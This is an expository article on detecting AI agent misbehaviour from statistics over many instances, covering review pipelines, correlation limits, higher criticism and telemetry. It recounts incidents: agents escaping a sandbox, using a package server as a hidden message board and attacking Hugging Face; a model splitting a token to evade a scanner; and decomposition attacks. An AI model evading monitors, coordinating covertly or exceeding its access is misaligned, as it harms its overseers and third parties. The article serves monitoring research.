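# Detecting Misbehaviour in Large Populations of AI Agents from Aggregate Statistics

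## What can statistics over many agents show that a review of single actions cannot?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. In the definition from *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), the model reads the conversation so far at each step and outputs either text or a tool call, which is a request to take an action such as running a command, fetching a web page or editing a file. The surrounding software adds the tool's output to the conversation, and the next step begins. An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own task and context.

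Many instances of one model routinely run at once. A provider serves thousands of customers from a single set of trained weights, and a laboratory assigns different experiments to different copies. An agent with a large job may also start subagents and give each a part. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time on its main internal platform in August 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

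There are two ways to watch so many agents for misbehaviour. Per-action review judges one action or one transcript at a time, without reference to other instances. A transcript is the record of one instance's inputs, actions, results and, where available, reasoning. A population-level detector raises an alarm from statistics over many instances, and the population is all the instances whose behaviour someone analyses together. The detector can use transcripts as well as telemetry, which means measurements from the surrounding infrastructure, such as compute, network and storage use.

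### How per-action review works

Review usually consists of several layers of checks, starting with those that need the least computation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such system for the coding agent Claude Code. Fixed rules allow actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files. Edits inside the project folder are also allowed, because the user can review them later in version control. All other actions, including shell commands, web requests and starting subagents, go to another language model, which acts as judge. The judge first gives a one-word verdict, under instructions to err towards blocking, and reasons at length only about the actions it flags. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's prose, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty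 in a session, the software stops the agent and refers the decision to the user.

On 10,000 real tool calls by employees, this pipeline blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It let through about nine (17%) of the 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached. With so few cases, the true rate could be much higher or lower.

Human reviewers seem to catch fewer dangerous commands than an automatic judge, at least when they approve commands one after another. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test in which a research vendor slipped one clearly dangerous command into the coding sessions of 1,053 paid testers. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic judge blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to justify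 a product change, and the testers were not working on their own code, so people with something to lose may refuse more often. These caveats less easily explain the fall over the session. OpenAI, writing about monitoring models' chains of thought (their written reasoning), also expected that manual review of agents' actions would almost certainly not scale.

In practice, people audit only a small fraction of what agents do. At Anthropic, an online monitor screens every action on the internal platform before execution. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A separate system checks the transcripts afterwards, flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and passes around 50 of those to people.

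### Misbehaviour that no single record reveals

Suppose a criminal wants the passwords of a hospital's staff. He asks an agent for four things, each from a different account: a list of the software the hospital uses, a polite email reminding employees to renew their passwords, a login page that matches a screenshot, and a script that saves form entries to a file. Web developers and office managers ask for such things every day, and a reviewer who judges each transcript fairly will approve all four. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* uses the term "decomposition attack" for splitting a harmful goal into pieces that would each pass a filter. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes how the hacking group GTG-1002 had Claude break an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which other Claude instances then carried out. In the hospital example,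 a monitor can detect the attack only by connecting the requests, perhaps because the same hospital's name appears in four accounts within an hour.

Coordination, meaning that instances act on information from, or agreement with, one another, can be just as hard to find in any one transcript. A company might have 300 instances write code and another 300 review it. The reviewers might approve 80% of changes overall but 99% of those whose description ends in a blank line, and give a sensible justification each time. Only a count over thousands of reviews would show that the blank line works as a signal between author and reviewer. Real cases so far have been cruder. Anderson describes a hidden message board that OpenAI's agents used during their July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 that coordinated through public code repositories across separate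 test runs. Some coordination is intended, such as that between a main agent and its subagents. It becomes a problem where the operator meant the instances to work apart or to check each other.

The third pattern is shared drift, in which all or most instances gradually move away from the record of normal behaviour in the same direction at once. Suppose 20,000 instances advise insurance customers, each handling 50 conversations a week. In a normal week, an instance recommends the more expensive of two suitable policies about 10 times. Over some months, this rises to 11. In a single instance, the rise can't be distinguished from chance, which alone moves the weekly count by about three either way, and each recommendation is defensible. Across the population, though, the weekly total rises from 200,000 to 220,000.

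Copies of one model are more likely to change their behaviour together than a workforce of different people, because they share weights and often an environment. Anderson distinguishes two ways a fault could reach many of them. It may pass from agent to agent, or a feature of a shared environment, such as a common code repository, may trigger the same fault in every agent that encounters that feature. He argues from the 2026 incidents that when one instance goes wrong because of something in its context, others are likely to do the same. If he is right, some shared changes will happen within an afternoon rather than gradually.

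The opposite case is a single catastrophic action. In one long session inside Anthropic, Claude attempted to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. The automatic judge flagged the commands before they ran. A population statistic would have been close to useless for preventing the damage, because one command among a billion monthly decisions would not noticeably shift an average, and an alarm that depends on accumulated data would have come after the deletion. Telemetry might well have registered the sudden drop in GPU use, but only once the damage was done.

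### Baselines, errors, outliers and shifts

Every population-level detector needs a baseline, which is a record of normal behaviour to compare new behaviour with. We can then measure how well the detector works by counting, and 1,000 hypothetical cases are enough to define the terms.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misbehaviour | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Innocent | 49 | 931 | 980 |
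| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly misbehaviour, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of misbehaviour that the detector flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly misbehaviour, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. Precision is low despite the high recall and low false positive rate, and it falls further as misbehaviour gets rarer.

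Papers often use other names for these quantities. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of 22 language models as monitors, reports a miss rate (one minus recall) and a false alarm rate (the false positive rate). Anthropic's 17% above is also a miss rate, so its judge had a recall of 83% on those 52 cases.

A case is an action or a transcript in per-action review, but for a population-level detector it could be an account, a pair of instances or a whole week of activity. An alarm about the insurance agents would flag a week but not identify which of a million conversations went wrong, if any one of them did. A recall of 80% over weeks therefore cannot be compared directly with a recall of 80% over transcripts.

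An outlier is an instance that behaves unlike the rest, such as an agent that sends forty times as much data out of the network as others with similar tasks. A detector finds it by comparing instances with each other at one time. In a population shift, all instances have changed since last month. If they have all changed by the same amount, they still look normal next to one another, so the detector has to compare the population with its own past. Comparing monthly means can in turn miss an outlier, because a single extreme instance among 30,000 barely changes the mean.

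Both comparisons can miss coordination. Each of the colluding code reviewers may have an ordinary approval rate, and the overall rate may equal last month's. But the relation between instances has changed, and the author's actions now help to predict the reviewer's.

The signals that a detector can draw on fall into four families:

- Resource use covers the compute, network traffic and storage that instances consume, singly or in total. The infrastructure records these, so they do not depend on the agent's own account of its work.
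- Action distributions describe how often instances take each kind of action. *Hodoscope* (2026), a monitoring tool, compares such distributions between groups of agents, say two models on the same benchmark, and points a human reviewer to whatever one group does disproportionately often.
- Correlations between instances concern whether agents act alike, or in response to one another, more than their tasks explain. To judge "more than", an analyst needs a null model, a description of what the data would look like if the suspected effect were absent.
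- Drift concerns change over time, in any of these quantities.

Most of these methods are borrowed from other fields. In the 1920s the physicist Walter Shewhart plotted measurements from telephone manufacturing on control charts, so that a factory could tell a real change in its process from ordinary scatter. Dorothy Denning's 1987 model of intrusion detection compared each computer user's activity with a statistical profile of that user's past. Card issuers trace stolen card data by looking for the one shop where many defrauded customers paid, much like looking for the one hospital that four innocent requests have in common. Agents and the people who misuse them are more like thieves and intruders than factory machines, because they try to stay inside the control limits.

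### Does safety carry over from one agent to a group?

The theoretical case for looking beyond single agents is that a group can be unsafe although each member is safe. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a minimal example. Let u₁ be access to a customer database, u₂ permission to send messages outside the company, and f the leaking of customer records. A single rule states that u₁ and u₂ together make f possible, while neither does so alone. Write cl(A) for everything that an agent can reach from a set A of capabilities by applying the rules until nothing new appears. Then:

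cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, but cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

A check on either agent alone finds that it can't reach anything forbidden, but together they can leak the records. Spera, who works for a company and has a provisional patent on the method, concedes that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied this kind of privilege escalation for decades. He examined 900 tool-use records from public benchmarks and found that 42.6% of the multi-tool ones contained steps that needed several preconditions at once. The structure behind the example is therefore common in everyday agent work, but the count does not show how often it leads to harm.

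Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach the same view through computability theory. They treat an agent as a fixed language model coupled to a general computing device, and count it as unsafe if it ever instructs the device to run a program from some dangerous class. No algorithm can decide for every agent whether it is unsafe. Limiting context, stored values and running time makes the question decidable, but it remains intractable in the worst case. They add that agents individually proven safe can produce unsafe behaviour when grouped.

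These results show that finding no problem with each agent does not guarantee that the group is safe, but they do not show that statistics will find what the individual checks miss. Spera's own remedy is a logical check on the group's pooled capabilities, which works if someone has written down the forbidden goals and the rules that lead to them. Statistics are most useful when nobody has written these down.

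There is also the practical objection that many harms that seem to require population statistics may only require better monitoring of single transcripts. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to get solutions held in an evaluation's backend. A scanner blocked its first attempt after detecting an authentication token. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled it while the program ran. Each step could pass if reviewed alone. OpenAI responded with a monitor that follows one agent's entire trajectory, which still counts as per-action review in the sense used here. When the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had earlier misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and those they missed were of low severity. OpenAI published no rates,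 so the size of the improvement is unknown, though an improvement is plausible.

This kind of review can also cover subagents. Anthropic's judge checks a task when one agent delegates it, because inside the subagent the delegating agent's instruction looks like a user's request. It checks again when the results come back, because the subagent may have read hostile instructions that hijacked it.

For harm that unfolds within one session, reading more of the transcript probably works better. It can catch the harm in time to stop the session, and it gives the human reviewer a particular passage to check. It doesn't help with the hospital passwords, the blank-line signal or the more expensive insurance policies, because even a perfect reader of single transcripts would have no grounds to object to any of them. Anthropic's offline monitoring is partly aimed at such cases. Mint reports that the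 company designed it to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents as well as immediate threats, but the article doesn't say how often it has succeeded. Any such detector also needs the records of all the instances involved in one place. A provider has these only for its own customers, so if the criminal spreads his four requests over four providers, none of them holds more than one innocent-looking transcript.

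## How do signals too weak to notice in one agent become visible across thousands?

For each of the insurance agents, the rise from 10 to 11 recommendations a week is only about a third of a standard deviation. Averaging over many agents partly cancels their random variation but leaves any shift they all share. How much this helps depends on how independent the agents' random variations are.

### The square-root gain

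Give each instance a score: its count for the week, minus the baseline average, divided by the baseline standard deviation. Under normal behaviour the scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Now suppose that all n instances shift by d standard deviations and vary independently of each other. The average score moves from 0 to d. Its variance is the sum of n variances of 1, divided by n², which comes to 1/n, so its standard deviation is 1/√n. The signal, meaning the shift in the average measured in standard deviations of that average, is then

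d ÷ (1/√n) = d√n.

When each of n = 1,000 instances shifts by d = 0.3 standard deviations, their average shifts by 9.5 standard errors. Control charts often set the alarm limit at three standard deviations, and an instance that hasn't shifted exceeds the upper limit by chance about once in 740 checks. An instance that has shifted by 0.3 exceeds it about once in 290 checks, so a reviewer would learn almost nothing from checking a single instance. The average of 1,000 shifted instances exceeds its own limit of three standard errors practically every time.

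Halving the size of a shift quadruples the number of instances needed to detect it. A signal of 3 standard errors takes 100 instances if each shifts by 0.3 standard deviations, and 10,000 if each shifts by 0.03. A population of 30,000, about the size of Anthropic's internal one, would in principle reveal a shift of less than 0.02 standard deviations. An alarm that sensitive would also go off for any harmless change of the same size, such as a seasonal discount on one of the policies.

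### What copies of one model have in common

Independence is a doubtful assumption for copies of one model, because they share the same weights, draw tasks from the same mix, and often have the same system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and tools. If a newspaper reports on burst pipes on Monday, all 20,000 insurance agents will have more conversations about water damage that week. If a search tool starts to return longer results, every instance that uses it will process more text. Instances that never communicate will still be correlated in this way, so the correlation doesn't mean that they are coordinating.

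Let r be the correlation between the scores of any two instances. The variance of the sum now contains n variances of 1 and also n(n − 1) covariances of r, one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

[n + n(n − 1)r] / n² = (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

When r = 0, this is 1/n, as before. When r is above 0, the covariances soon outweigh the other terms because there are so many of them. The table shows the signal for d = 0.3.

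| Instances | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 9.5 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 300 | 3.0 | 1.3 |

A correlation of 0.01 between instances is too small to find by comparing two of them, but it cuts the signal from 1,000 instances by more than two thirds. A signal of 2.9 standard deviations crosses the three-standard-deviation limit a little under half the time, and one of 1.3 crosses it about one time in twenty.

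Adding instances hardly helps, because each score behaves like the sum of a part unique to that instance and a part shared by all instances. Averaging removes the unique parts, but the shared part has variance r however many instances there are. The signal therefore can't exceed d/√r, which is 3.0 for r = 0.01 and 1.34 for r = 0.05.

A group of n correlated instances is as informative as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. This formula comes from survey sampling, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) credits it to Kish (1965). At r = 0.01, a thousand instances are as informative as 91 independent ones, and at r = 0.05 they are as informative as 20.

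Fortuna and Bertalanič also measured how strongly copies correlate. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to questions asking for rough numerical estimates, and grouped copies of the same model into teams of up to thirty. Across questions, the errors of two copies correlated at 0.906, so a team of thirty was equivalent to about 1.1 independent members. Averaging a team's answers reduced error by a median of only 1.7% relative to a single copy, whereas independent, unbiased answers would have reduced it by 74–79%.

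But nearly all of this correlation came from the questions. Each model erred in a particular direction on certain questions, and every copy made the same error. Once the researchers measured each answer against the model's own average for the same question and run, the correlation between teammates fell to roughly zero. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports a similar result for the cooperative card game Hanabi. Copies of one model were wrong together far more often than they would have been if their errors were independent, and most of the excess came from some cases being harder than others.

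This makes detection somewhat easier, because an analyst can remove the task mix's contribution to r by comparing each instance with the baseline for the same kind of task. The analyst also needs to adjust for the prompt. Some of Fortuna and Bertalanič's runs used different versions of the prompt, and when the researchers did not account for which run an error came from, teammates' errors correlated at up to 0.65 in one model. But adjusting for everything that instances share may also remove the signal of misbehaviour, if a shared prompt or shared weights cause it.

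Mixing in other models doesn't restore independence either. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a correlation of 0.591 between different models' answers to the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors on multiple-choice tests correlate more strongly when the models share a developer or base architecture, and when they are more accurate. Fortuna and Bertalanič saw no clear effect of model family, perhaps because their task was different.

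All these experiments measured errors on fixed questions. Deployed instances mostly have different tasks, so the correlation in their network traffic, for example, could be far below 0.9. But that correlation would have to be below about 0.001 for the average of 1,000 instances to keep even 70% of the signal-to-noise ratio it would have if the instances were independent.

### The cost of assuming independence

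Ignoring the correlation makes the analyst overconfident, which may be worse than having a weak signal. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) derives how far averaging can reduce error when all the agents read the same document. If the document's error has variance σ², the variance of the averaged error cannot fall below σ², however many agents read it. If the agents also run on the same model, and their reading errors (variance ν²) have correlation γ, this minimum rises to σ² + γν².

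Bara tested this with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model, which read short memos about fictional companies and estimated their revenue. The reading errors correlated at 0.719. His variance estimates imply that any number of reports on one memo is worth at most about 1.2 independent reports. He then combined the reports as if they were independent and computed intervals that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. They contained it 94.0% of the time with one report, but only 26.3% with 32 reports on the same memo. With 16 reports on 16 separate memos, they contained it 92.7% of the time, so the number of reports did not cause the drop.

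Treating correlated instances as independent causes false alarms in a detector. For 1,000 instances with a correlation of r = 0.05, the formula for independent instances gives the average a standard deviation of 0.032, but the true one is 0.226. An alarm limit set at three of the assumed standard deviations is 0.095, and chance alone pushes the average above it in about a third of weeks. At r = 0.01, this still happens in about 18% of weeks.

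The correlation therefore has to be estimated from data. One week's scores are not enough, because the common part moves them all by the same amount, which looks exactly like a shared shift. Past weeks are more useful. If the average of 1,000 instances has varied from week to week with a standard deviation of 0.1, rather than 0.03, then r is about 0.01. This estimate assumes that the instances behaved normally in those weeks and that the coming weeks will bring similar news, customers and tool updates.

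### When only a few instances misbehave

Suppose 10,000 instances are running and about 40 misbehave, perhaps because only those 40 opened a web page with hostile instructions in it. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, studied the general form of this problem. In their model, if nothing is wrong, every score comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If something is wrong, a small fraction ε of the scores comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and the same standard deviation. The analyst doesn't know ε, μ or which scores are affected, and tests only whether ε is above zero.

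The average is a poor test here. If each of the 40 misbehaving instances shifts by 1.36 standard deviations, the average over all 10,000 rises by 0.0054, about half the noise of 0.01. About 220 instances would have to misbehave to raise the average by three times the noise.

Looking only at the largest score would usually miss the misbehaving instances. The largest of 10,000 innocent scores is typically close to 4, and an instance that has shifted by 1.36 rarely scores that high. The evidence is a slight surplus of fairly high scores below that level.

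Higher criticism is a way to measure this surplus. The statistician John Tukey introduced the idea with a story about a psychologist who runs 250 tests and reports that 11 are significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey suggested testing how far the number of significant results exceeds what chance would produce. Donoho and Jin extended this from the 5% level to a range of levels, since nobody knows beforehand at which level the surplus will appear.

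The calculation starts by converting each score into a p-value, the probability that an innocent instance would score at least as high. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, writes p₍ᵢ₎ for the i-th smallest, and computes for each i

√n × (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)).

Here i/n is the fraction of instances with a p-value of p₍ᵢ₎ or less, and p₍ᵢ₎ is the fraction that chance would produce. The rest of the formula converts the difference between them to standard deviations. The higher criticism statistic is the largest of these values, usually over the smaller half of the p-values. Because the smallest p-values can inflate it by chance, Donoho and Jin recommend a version that leaves out those below 1/n. In simulations of populations of roughly this size in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015), this version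 exceeded about 3.2 only 5% of the time when nothing was wrong.

How large must the shift be? Write the misbehaving fraction as ε = n^(−β), so that a larger β means rarer misbehaviour, and the shift as μ = √(2s ln n), so that a larger s means a stronger effect. The detection boundary is the smallest s at which any test can succeed:

- s = β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4
- s = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1.

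Above the boundary, the chances of a false alarm and of a miss both go to zero as n grows. Below it, no test does much better than guessing. Higher criticism works everywhere above the boundary and doesn't require knowing β or s. A test of the largest score needs s to exceed (1 − √(1 − β))² for every β in the range, so it is weaker when β is below 3/4.

Forty instances in 10,000 correspond to β = 0.6. The boundary is then at s = 0.1, a shift of √(0.2 × 9.21), or about 1.4 standard deviations. The largest-score test requires s = 0.135, a shift of about 1.6. So a shift just above 1.4 standard deviations is detectable in theory, although it cannot be detected from the average and is slightly too small for the largest-score test.

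These figures are correct in the limit as n grows, but 10,000 instances is a small number for this theory. At a shift of 1.36, the most informative count is of scores above 2.7, twice the shift, because innocent scores are much rarer there while some misbehaving ones remain. About 33 innocent instances exceed 2.7 by chance, but only 3 or 4 misbehaving ones do. The innocent count has a week-to-week standard deviation of nearly 6, so the misbehaving instances raise the total by about 0.6 standard deviations, which is too little to notice.

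If the shift is 2.5 instead, about 12 of the 40 would score above 3, on top of the 13 or so expected by chance. That surplus is about 3.3 standard deviations, just past the critical value. The largest-score test would also raise an alarm roughly 70% of the time, so higher criticism has no great advantage at this size.

The advantage grows with the population. Donoho and Jin simulated a million scores, of which a thousand had shifted by about 2. These shifts move the average by only 2 standard deviations, but counting the scores above 3.5 gives a surplus of about 4.7 standard deviations. Over 100 repetitions, the statistic's values with the shifted scores were well separated from its values without them. Donoho and Jin warn that detection close to the boundary can require enormous samples, and they left open whether their motivating examples, such as the early detection of a bioweapon attack,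 were realistic.

### Unknown baselines and shared noise

The theory also assumes that innocent scores are independent and that their distribution is known exactly. The second assumption seems to me more fragile for AI agents.

Higher criticism depends on the far end of the distribution, where there is little data and agents with unusual but legitimate tasks can easily score high. Suppose that 0.30% of innocent instances score above 3, rather than the 0.135% expected under a normal distribution. Among 10,000 instances, 30 would then score above 3 instead of 13 or 14. That surplus of 4.5 standard deviations would raise an alarm even though no agent had misbehaved.

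One remedy is to calculate p-values from past records instead of a formula for the distribution. In their review, Donoho and Jin describe how Neill and Lingwall do this in disease surveillance. If d of a region's last T counts were higher than the current count, the current count's p-value is (d + 1)/(T + 1). With 52 weeks of history, the smallest possible p-value is 1/53, or about 0.019, but a score of 3 corresponds to a p-value of 0.00135. Each instance would need about 740 weeks of its own records to reach that value, so an analyst would have to pool the histories of many instances with similar tasks.

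Correlation between readings also affects this statistic, though less simply than it affects the average. According to *Properties of higher criticism under strong dependence* (2008), the statistic behaves much the same when only neighbouring readings are correlated, but strong dependence can change it so much that it needs a different critical value. Hall and Jin (2010), in *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise*, show that an analyst who knows the correlations can use them to improve detection. In their framework, independent noise is the hardest case, and noise that is identical in every reading is easy to remove.

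Copies of one model come close to this easy case if their correlation is due to one common part. Subtracting the population's average from every score removes the common part and leaves the 40 misbehaving instances almost exactly as far from the rest as before. The correlation that limits the signal from a shared shift therefore need not hide a few outliers. The subtraction also removes any shift that all instances share, so the analyst needs a separate test for that. In real populations, some instances may share a prompt and others a tool, and most of Hall and Jin's results require the analyst to know the pattern of correlations.

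### Detecting misbehaviour and finding the instances responsible

An alarm from higher criticism means that too many instances have high scores, but it doesn't identify which of them are misbehaving. With a shift of 1.36, flagging every instance that scores above 2.7 would yield about 37 instances, of which 3 or 4 are misbehaving, for a precision of about 10% and a recall of about 9%.

Identifying individual instances takes a much larger shift. In the theory it becomes possible at s = β, which for 40 instances in 10,000 means a shift of about 3.3 standard deviations, compared with 1.4 for detection. At that shift, flagging scores above 3.3 catches about 20 of the 40, along with 4 or 5 innocent instances. When the shift is between the detection and identification boundaries, methods that limit the proportion of innocent instances among those flagged will flag hardly any instances. The operator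 may still be able to estimate how many instances are misbehaving by using the estimator of ε that Cai, Jin and Low developed from higher criticism.

More data on the same instances can make each one's shift large enough to detect. If the 40 keep misbehaving and their weekly scores vary independently, averaging six weeks raises each one's shift from 1.36 to 3.3 (1.36 × √6). But many instances last only for one session, so the operator would have to add scores by account or by machine instead. An attacker who knows this can move to new accounts.

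A weak score can also help decide which transcripts people read. Among 37 transcripts picked at random, an expected 0.15 come from misbehaving instances, compared with 3 or 4 among the 37 highest scorers. Anthropic's offline monitoring already passes about 50 transcripts a week to people, so this load is manageable. Ranking by score only works if a reader can recognise the misbehaviour in a single transcript, which they cannot do when a task is split into harmless parts.

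When all instances share a shift, no particular subset is responsible for it. The insurance agents with the highest scores are mostly those that happened to have an unusual week, so reading their transcripts would be little more useful than reading any others. The operator has to look for the cause in what the agents have in common, for example by giving some of them last month's prompt and checking whether their recommendations return to the old rate.

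## What did resource use and infrastructure records show in the incidents of 2026?

Most large computer systems keep records of their own operation, whether or not anyone suspects misbehaviour. For a population of agents, the most useful telemetry covers five things:

- Tokens and compute: how much text each instance reads and produces, and how much processor time and memory its programs take.
- Network requests: which addresses an instance contacts, when, and how much data goes each way.
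- Storage: which files and directories appear, how large they are and which login created them.
- Denied requests: attempts to reach an address or read a file for which the instance has no permission.
- Accounts and roles: new accounts, new administrator rights, and the permissions under which each service acts.

Resource use and infrastructure records don't show why an agent acted. A log may list 4,000 requests from one instance to a package server, which supplies software, but not whether the agent was installing programs or leaving notes for other agents. However, the agent doesn't write the log, whereas it writes most of its transcript and may be able to alter the machine that produces the tool results recorded there.

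### Adjusting resource use for the task

Raw totals mostly reflect task size. An agent building a large program might request 90 packages an hour all day, while one filling in a spreadsheet might request 64 an hour for ten minutes. The spreadsheet agent is the unusual one if spreadsheet tasks normally need two.

An analyst can adjust for this in two steps. Dividing the count by running time, or by tokens, makes long and short runs comparable. Comparing the resulting rate with earlier runs of the same task then gives a score:

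score = log₂(x/m) / s.

Here x is the instance's rate, m is the median rate in earlier runs of that task, and s is the standard deviation of the earlier log₂ rates. The logarithm keeps a few very heavy runs from dominating the scale. If s = 1 for both tasks, the spreadsheet agent scores log₂(64/2) = 5. If the median for the big program is 75 packages an hour, the other agent scores log₂(90/75), or about 0.3.

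Denied requests need to be analysed differently because most runs have none. If runs average half a denial each and denials occur independently, about one run in 5,800 should have five or more. But agents often retry refused requests, so one broken link can produce fifty denials. Counting the different addresses refused avoids most of this problem.

All of this requires each record to identify the instance and its task. In OpenAI's research environment, many workloads shared a login for the package server, so a count by login would have combined their activity.

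### The Hugging Face incident as a series of signals

In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, is an outside account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities and risks of AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and internal investigation from their review, so OpenAI is the only source for the history of the alerts.

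The agents were working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a given weakness in a program and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. Each agent had its own container, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The containers could get software packages from Artifactory, a server that OpenAI hosted internally. Agents in different containers could all write to this server, and they began to leave messages there.

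The dates below come from OpenAI, and the figures for 8–13 July from Wijk and colleagues.

| Date in 2026 | What happened or what the records contained | Who noticed | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 April | An agent wrote a file of its own to Artifactory | Nobody at the time, as far as OpenAI reports | No response |
| 12 May | An agent left a note asking for a file missing from its task | Other agents, from 13 May | They added notes of their own |
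| About 26 May | Messages between agents, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | OpenAI mentions no action |
| 27 June | A sweep of network ports inside the research environment | A security monitoring tool, then responders | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Artifactory failed after sustained high-volume activity | Monitoring systems, then responders | OpenAI took the server offline and rebuilt it |
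| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resumed | | |
| 8–13 July | About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack | OpenAI mentions no internal alert | No response until 19 July |
| 19 July | Unusual identity-related calls from Artifactory's roles | The security monitoring tool | Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |

### Signals that people saw and did not act on

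After the alert of 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced the port sweep, a systematic check of which services respond on a network, to an ExploitGym run. They also found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network, but they let the run continue. Agents had gained administrator rights on Artifactory the day before, though OpenAI doesn't say whether the responders knew this.

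The outage of 4 July was harder to ignore because the server had stopped working. During the recovery, responders found an unauthorised account, new repositories and changed settings. They revoked the agents' credentials and closed the route agents had used to become administrators. The people who handled the June alert had already found the message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it or how much the communication between agents mattered.

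OpenAI therefore repaired the server and resumed the evaluations with the same kind of agents and the same unsolvable tasks. The main model involved had also gone through training while agents were using the earlier board. Agents reached the internet again less than 48 hours after the rebuilt server came online, and by the evening of 8 July they had a new board.

The observation in late May came earliest of all. OpenAI doesn't say how the internal team made it or whom the team told.

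These cases lacked a rule about who must stop a run, and on what evidence. A more sensitive detector would probably have changed little in any of them. OpenAI has since adopted such a rule for its monitors of agents' reasoning. Teams that receive a severe alert should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The port sweep was real, so if a rule like this had covered it, the run would presumably have stopped on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in.

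### The week without an internal alert

Within three hours of the new board's first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on it, not counting files. Activity peaked on 11 July, when most agents on the board were taking part in the attack. Yet OpenAI's report mentions no internal alert between 5 and 19 July.

One reason is that OpenAI had focused its monitoring of agents' reasoning mainly on its staff's use of coding agents, and less on research runs like these. The company says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary tests, the reviewer it offers to customers would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested.

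These results favour per-action review. They are plausible because the agents' reasoning often described the cheating openly. But OpenAI ran the tests afterwards, on behaviour it already knew about, and did not publish how often the same monitors flag runs with no misbehaviour.

Hugging Face had no agent transcripts to read. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI-assisted anomaly detection first revealed the attack. SecurityBrief UK reports that the company used a language model to sort its security telemetry, and that correlations between the resulting signals exposed the break-in. Infrastructure records were therefore enough for the victim, at least, to detect these agents. The main attack began on Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face later changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

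Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face could identify the whole operation from its own records. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without naming OpenAI's agents as the cause. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and said its investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside account.

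The alert that led OpenAI there came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began to stop the evaluation at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from an internal store.

### Statistics that OpenAI could have computed

Some of the clearest evidence came from counting the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Across many attempts, no model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

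If the tasks discussed on the board had been chosen at random, about 22% of them would have come from the unsolved group. In a random sample of 50 tasks, about 11 would be unsolved, give or take 3, but at the observed share of 93%, 46 or 47 would be. Agents can have discussed at most about 213 tasks in total, because 93% of the tasks discussed were unsolved and only 198 unsolved tasks existed. That total would include at most about 15 of the 700 solvable tasks.

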